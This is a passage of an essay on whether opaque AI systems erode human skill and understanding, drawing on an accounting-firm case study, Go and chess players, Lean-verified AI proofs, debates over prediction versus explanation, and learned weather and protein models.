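None of these studies shows that people lost skill because the systems were opaque. The programmers could read every line the assistant gave them, and those who had it write all their code still learned little. An accounting firm in northern Europe is an even clearer case, because its staff forgot how to do a task that conventional software had done for them. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs what happened from 25 interviews with 16 people.

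The task was to track how clients' buildings, vehicles and machines lose value. A company's accounts and its tax return can use different methods for this. Suppose a machine costs €100,000. The accounts might write off €10,000 every year, while the tax return writes off a quarter of the remaining value, which is €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. The two records differ by €15,000 after one year and €23,750 after two, and an accountant has to record this difference correctly or the figures will stop matching.

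From 2008 the firm used a specialised program that calculated all this and produced finished tax reports. The supplier offered training, and the program could show the logic behind its calculations, but the accountants rarely used this feature. One of them, who had been at the firm for 15 years, recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". Another often stopped paying attention during internal training. The firm made one employee responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date.

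In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general accounting system that lacked these functions, and the employee responsible for training left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. The old program had recorded the differences between the two methods, but the accountants hadn't fully realised that it did this or that anyone needed to, so nobody did it after the change. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's supplier to correct the figures.

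Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the explanations may have encouraged the accountants to rely on the program, since they could assume an explanation would be there if they needed it. The program was also very reliable, so they had little reason to check it. The study covered only one firm, and the researchers inferred the loss of skill from what people remembered, without testing it. Two of the accountants had also joined at about the time the firm adopted the program and may never have learned the harder parts of the task. Still, the case shows that people can lose skill just by delegating work, even when the system can show them every step.

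Opacity probably matters more when people try to recover lost skills. The accountants studied old records in the program, extracted its spreadsheets to work out its method, and read its manual and the tax rules. The firm made training compulsory and had staff write their own manuals, and by mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. Staff who had relied on an opaque model could still have studied the tax rules, but they would have found it much harder to work out how the model had handled past cases.

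### What building a system leaves behind

The physicians who helped to build MYCIN had to put their knowledge into written rules, whereas radiologists who help to train a model only have to label scans. If those radiologists retire, the hospital keeps their labels but has no record of how they reached them.

How much this matters depends on how good the written record would have been, and MYCIN's had large gaps. Professions also pass on knowledge in other ways, such as through textbooks and apprenticeships. But building an expert system requires an organisation to ask its specialists what they know while they still work there, and training a learned model does not.

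### Go and chess players who learned from opaque programs

Some of the best evidence against a general decline comes from board games, where programs have been far better than people for years. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They estimated the quality of each move by using a strong Go program to compare it with the alternatives.

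The quality of professional Go play had changed little for decades. It improved markedly after March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built on neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had tried in the same position before, and the quality of these new moves improved. Because the researchers used a program to judge the moves, players could score well by memorising openings that a program rates highly, without knowing why they work. Even so, this is hard to describe as a loss of skill.

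In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, for ideas that people might not know. They looked for patterns in its network's activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from worse ones. They kept a pattern as a possible concept only if they could teach it to a weaker version of the network with examples and it seemed new compared with human games.

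Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles. The study had no comparison group, so general practice might account for some of the improvement. The grandmasters had to work out each concept from AlphaZero's moves, with no explanation in words. They could do this because they already knew a great deal about chess, and a beginner might have learned nothing from the same moves.

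Go and chess professionals also have a strong reason to keep learning, because they must compete without a program's help. The accountants had no comparable reason until they lost their software. Regular practice may not be enough, though. After AI arrived, the Polish endoscopists still did almost half of their examinations without it, yet they found adenomas less often in those examinations than they had before. Bainbridge thought people need to see the results of their work as well as practise it. A Go player can find out the same day whether a new idea was good, but an endoscopist who misses an adenoma may never hear about it.

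## Correct results that nobody understands in science and mathematics

A doctor who asks why a model made a diagnosis may worry that the diagnosis is wrong, or may accept it and still want to know the reason. Arguments about medicine and law tend to mix these concerns, because people in those fields want explanations largely to catch mistakes. Mathematics separates them, because a computer can check a proof so thoroughly that hardly any doubt about the result remains, even if no mathematician understands why the theorem is true.

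### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a proof assistant, a language in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules. The kernel can have bugs, and AI models found several in 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) therefore recommends checking a proof with several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four extra kernels. One of them, con-leche, has its own proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Mathematicians used it in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

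A Lean proof is a more complete trace than anything MYCIN printed, since it includes every step and the rule that permits it. It can still be useless to a reader. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long and would take five months to read nonstop at one line per second. The proof is opaque by Humphreys' definition because nobody can survey its steps. But people can understand how Lean's kernel checks proofs, which gives them a much stronger reason to trust the result than the track record that computational reliabilists often have to rely on.

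Somebody must still confirm that the computer checked the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. This looks correct but is false in Lean, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well formed but reject any proof of it. An expert would spot the mistake at once, but other statements are much harder to check. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

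The largest release of AI mathematics came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given to an unreleased model. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems have code, but in around 38 of these cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed that it covered more.

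The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code. For the roughly 400 papers without code, people are in the same position as the pneumonia researchers, and following the argument is still one of the main ways to tell whether it is right. Once people have checked a theorem's statement and Lean has accepted its proof, they need another reason to want to understand the argument.

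### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

Many mathematicians think understanding has always been the purpose of mathematics. Collas (2026) quotes William Thurston, a leading geometer, who wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce "is human understanding". In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, applied this idea to AI in the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that language models can now solve major problems, but describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They think AI companies are harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

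The declaration explains why solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for understanding. Somebody who solved one almost certainly had a new idea, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until a student could learn it from a textbook. A company that announces a proof in a hurry and moves on to the next one skips most of this process. The medallists also worry about credit, and about students, who develop their skills by working on problems.

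Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign, gives a good example of what people can learn from a problem even if they never solve it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He began with cubes, and looked at the differences between them, then at the differences between those:

| | |
|---|---|
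| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences again | 12, 18, 24 |
| And again | 6, 6 |

The last row is always 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1. He discovered that the last row for fourth powers is always 24, which is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and that higher powers follow the same rule. He failed to prove the theorem but found a pattern he hadn't been looking for. If someone had given him a certificate that the theorem was true, he would have known more about Fermat's problem but would probably have learned less about numbers.

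Some mathematicians were unimpressed by the declaration. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians have always used theorems whose proofs they haven't fully understood. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups took decades and thousands of pages, more than any individual could fully absorb. In the same post, M. Levent Doğan complains that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers, so they can hardly object when machines do it well. He also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become excellent at proving theorems but stay bad at explaining them.

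Nguyen's comparison has the same weakness as the one between learned models and jet engines, because every part of the classification had an author who understood it, but a new AI proof may not. His point about use is stronger, because many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without reading the proof.

A surprising answer is also worth having before anyone can explain it. Multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^ω steps, and computer scientists had spent more than fifty years trying to find the exponent ω. OpenAI proved in November 2026 that it is exactly 9/4. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes colleagues of Aaronson's who had been extremely confident that it was 2. They now know they were wrong, and that multiplying tables of 10,000 rows takes about ten times as many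 steps as they had hoped. Even if they don't follow the proof, they can stop looking for a method that takes about *n*² steps, because none exists.

### Whether people catch up

The medallists' worry would be less serious if people came to understand AI proofs after a short delay. This happened with a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in the late 2000s. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random strings of 0s and 1s with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs.

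The conjecture itself is about polynomials, which can represent the probability that the quantum computer answers yes. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example with four bits, each 0 or 1:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

A bit's influence is the average, over all inputs, of the squared change in *f* from flipping that bit. Flipping *x*₄ always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of *x*₃ is 0.01. Flipping *x*₁ changes *f* by 0.2, but only when *x*₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial of this kind stays between 0 and 1 and varies noticeably, at least one bit must have a substantial influence, however many bits there are. If so, an ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, work out what polynomial remains, and repeat this until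 the probability hardly varies. The quantum computer's answer can then be predicted roughly after reading only a few bits.

Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, ran a research system on an unreleased Anthropic model and had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) admits that he hasn't yet understood the proof. He believes it because the proof assistant Lean verified it and because human experts have gone through it and understood it.

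Four of those experts, who had received the proof earlier, published a readable account of it the day after PSI's announcement. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) organise the argument into four main steps and connect each one to existing research. They prove a weaker numerical bound than the original because this makes the key ideas easier to see. They used public AI models to help prepare the account, which gives some support to Doğan's view that AI can explain as well as prove.

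This is close to the best case, though. The same four people had proved a special case of the conjecture in August, and the AI's proof built on ideas they knew. Dana Moshkovitz had a worse experience with the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. She had worked on it for much of her career, and OpenAI's release in October included a proof with a Lean certificate. In text messages her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she describes the paper as so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model for one of the paper's basic claims, it had to assemble the answer from remarks scattered throughout the text. But this was her reaction on the first night, so it's weak evidence that the proof will stay obscure.

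Some gaps in understanding last for decades. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Later mathematicians reduced the number of cases, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier had a proof assistant check the whole argument. Forty years after the original, every known proof still needed a computer. People understand the strategy, which is to show that every map contains one of the listed arrangements and that none of these can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. Nobody has a short explanation of why all the cases work out, and there may not be one.

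Even if people could eventually understand every proof, they might not have time. Suppose AI systems prove 50 important theorems a month and mathematicians can understand 20. After a year, 360 theorems would be waiting, which is 18 months of work, and after two years the backlog would take three years to clear. Aaronson describes something like this on a small scale, when he and his guests were still trying to understand proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, and the matrix result arrived during the same dinner.

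Mathematicians would start such a queue with the theorems they cared about most, so those would probably not wait long. The loss would mostly be among results that seemed unimportant, because nobody would find out whether their proofs contained useful ideas. Better explanations from AI would raise the 20, but somebody would still have to spend time learning from them.

### An older dispute about prediction and explanation

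Other sciences can't check a result with a kernel. Well before large neural networks, scientists were arguing about whether accurate predictions are enough. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures in statistics. Statisticians in the first assume a simple equation for how nature produces the data, estimate its parameters and interpret them. Those in the second treat that process as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well on new cases. Breiman thought 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and that it had led them to draw confident conclusions about their equations instead of about the world.

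Breiman argued that data often can't decide between explanations. With 30 possible causes, there are 142,506 ways to choose five of them for an equation. The best equation may predict only slightly better than many others that use different causes. A researcher who publishes it has an explanation that is easy to read, but little reason to believe it over the others. Breiman also argued that accurate models can reveal more about nature. When he predicted which hepatitis patients would survive, random forests were wrong 12.3% of the time and a standard equation 17.4%, and different medical facts turned out to be important in the forests.

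David Cox, who had developed some of the most widely used equations in medical statistics, replied that scientists often need to predict what will happen under conditions their data don't cover, for example how many cancers people would avoid if doctors used fewer X-rays. No held-out test set can show whether a model gets such a prediction right. The pneumonia researchers had the same difficulty with asthma, and it seems a better reason for wanting explanations than the satisfaction they give.

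The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that statistical models of language succeed only at imitating data, and that this is not what scientists mean by success. In a 2012 interview he imagined replacing a physics department with a computer that analyses endless videos of what happens outside the window. He said the computer would predict what comes next better than the physicists could, but would explain nothing.

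Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, answered Chomsky in a 2011 essay, pointing out that statistics can reveal where tidy rules are wrong. Children learn the spelling rule "i before e except after c", but in the English text that Norvig counted, "cie" was nearly three times as common as "cei". Chomsky claimed in 1957 that no statistical model could distinguish "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical, from the same words backwards, since neither had ever occurred. In 2000 Fernando Pereira built a simple statistical model that rated the grammatical version about 200,000 times as probable.

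Current language models show that Norvig was right about what statistical models could do, but that doesn't answer Chomsky's question of why human languages have the grammar they do. Chomsky has more recently argued that language models can't help answer it, because they would learn languages impossible for humans as easily as real ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this claim in 2024 by training small models on English and on scrambled versions of it, and the models learned the scrambled versions less well. The experiment doesn't explain human grammar, but it shows that scientists can use an opaque model to test an explanation.

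### Science beyond human comprehension

The physicist Matthew Schwartz goes further than Breiman or Norvig. He thinks people should expect science to move past what they can understand, and should welcome it. *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (Schwartz, 2022) gives the example of detecting top quarks, very short-lived particles that physicists identify from the spray of other particles they leave. Physicists traditionally look for known signs in the spray, such as evidence of a W boson. Neural networks trained on simulated collisions do significantly better without being given the theory.

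Physicists can extract a few simple measurements from such a network, but the network always does better than those measurements. Schwartz argues that this gap is the source of the network's power and that the gap will grow. Physicists value symmetry and good notation partly because these help them think, but a machine may not need either. It may rely on concepts that human minds are incapable of grasping.

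He supports this by comparing the sizes of brains and models. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and PaLM, a large language model at the time, had 540 billion parameters. If models grew tenfold every year, as he estimated, they would match the brain in size in a little over two years and then exceed it.

*On interpretability in AI* (Golubeva, 2022) is a reply in which the physicist Anna Golubeva says she "maximally" disagrees. She doubts that one parameter is equivalent to one connection in a brain, and notes that abilities depend on data as well as size. Her main objection is that scientists who don't understand a model can't know when it will fail. She describes a model that classified X-rays from one laboratory well and those from another badly, because it relied largely on laboratory markers at the edge of the images. She argues that a model isn't much use for science if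 scientists can use it only where they already know the answers.

Golubeva also thinks people should expect explanations from these machines because people build them. This is the weakest part of her reply because "build" may only mean running a training process, as it may in Feynman's remark.

Events since 2022 support parts of both essays. Schwartz looked forward to reading AI papers that solved long-standing problems, and he got them within four years, whereas Golubeva had thought language models were far from writing a coherent scientific paper. Schwartz also expected such research to advance beyond his ability to follow it, but the four people who explained the Aaronson-Ambainis proof could follow it. Golubeva's worry about hidden failures doesn't apply to a proof that Lean has checked, but it applies fully to Schwartz's own example, because a network that learned from simulated collisions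 might depend on a flaw in the simulation. Physicists have to compare it with real collisions to find out.

### Evidence that links a model to the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks this sort of comparison matters more than whether anyone can see inside the model. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), she argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the two.

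The economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of racial segregation is completely transparent. He put two types of coin on a checkerboard to represent households of different races. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type, so a coin with eight neighbours stays if five are different and moves if six are. Even with such mild preferences, the board ends up segregated.

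The model is easy to follow, but it didn't explain why any real city was segregated. It showed only how segregation *could* arise without racist institutions. To claim that it did arise this way, researchers needed evidence about why real families moved, and they got limited evidence twenty years later. Sullivan points out that knowing more about the program would not have helped. Nobody needs to track each coin on the board or know the programming language.

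She then applies this to Deep Patient, a neural network that learned from the hospital records of about 700,000 people and predicted 78 diseases, including schizophrenia. Its predictions show that records alone contain enough information to predict these diseases to some extent, but they don't explain why a particular patient becomes ill. Sullivan argues that this is mostly because nobody has established whether the patterns the network uses are connected to the causes of disease or only correlate with disease. She accepts that a model would explain very little if people knew only its inputs and outputs, but she thinks engineers know more than that about neural networks.

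Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in 2022 that her claim holds only for a weak sense of understanding. To explain a phenomenon with a model, they argue, people need to know what in the model produces the result. They know this in Schelling's case because the preference for similar neighbours is written into the rule. The model therefore already provided an explanation, which evidence about real families could then confirm.

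Weather forecasting is a good test of this disagreement and close to Chomsky's imaginary physics department. Conventional forecasts solve equations for the movement of air and heat. Learned models such as Google DeepMind's GenCast learn from about forty years of past weather and use none of these equations. In results published in December 2024, GenCast beat the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. In February 2025, the centre began running its own learned model alongside the conventional one.

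Researchers have also tested whether such models respond to changes as the atmosphere does. In 2024 Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam added an artificial heat source over the tropics in Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei. The model's winds changed in the pattern that theory predicts, although its training data contained nothing exactly like this. A year earlier, Tobias Selz and George Craig had found that tiny errors in the starting conditions grew too slowly in the same model. In the real atmosphere such errors grow very fast, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. A scientist who used Pangu-Weather to study this limit would have wrongly concluded that there isn't one.

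Qiang Sun and colleagues reported in 2025 that a weather model trained without any strong tropical cyclones could not forecast the strongest storms and predicted weaker ones instead. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean region, the model could still forecast some there, apparently by using what it had learned from other regions.

These results largely favour Sullivan. The researchers did not have to interpret a model's weights to learn which questions it could answer. The results also show that the evidence has to match the question, because a model can be excellent at predicting tomorrow's winds and misleading about the limits of forecasting. But in each case the researchers already had a theory or a record of real storms to compare with the model. Before Pangu-Weather existed, meteorologists understood why heat over the tropics moves the winds, so they learned more from the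 experiment about the model than about the weather.

Protein-structure prediction is a harder case for Sullivan's view, because people started with less theory. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Since 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted many of these shapes about as accurately as experiments can measure them, so the evidence linking its predictions to real proteins is very good. Biologists use the predictions to work out what proteins do, but they have still not learned from AlphaFold how a chain finds its shape. A newer version, AlphaFold 3, also predicts where other molecules attach to a protein. In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues replaced the parts of one protein that hold a molecule called ATP in place, and AlphaFold 3 and similar models kept placing ATP in the same pocket. The models had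 apparently learned where ATP usually goes without learning the forces that keep it there.

Sullivan could fairly reply that her account predicts this result, because people have plenty of evidence linking AlphaFold to the shapes of proteins and almost none linking it to the process of folding. But to get the missing evidence, somebody would first have to know what steps AlphaFold goes through, and then compare them with the steps by which a protein folds.
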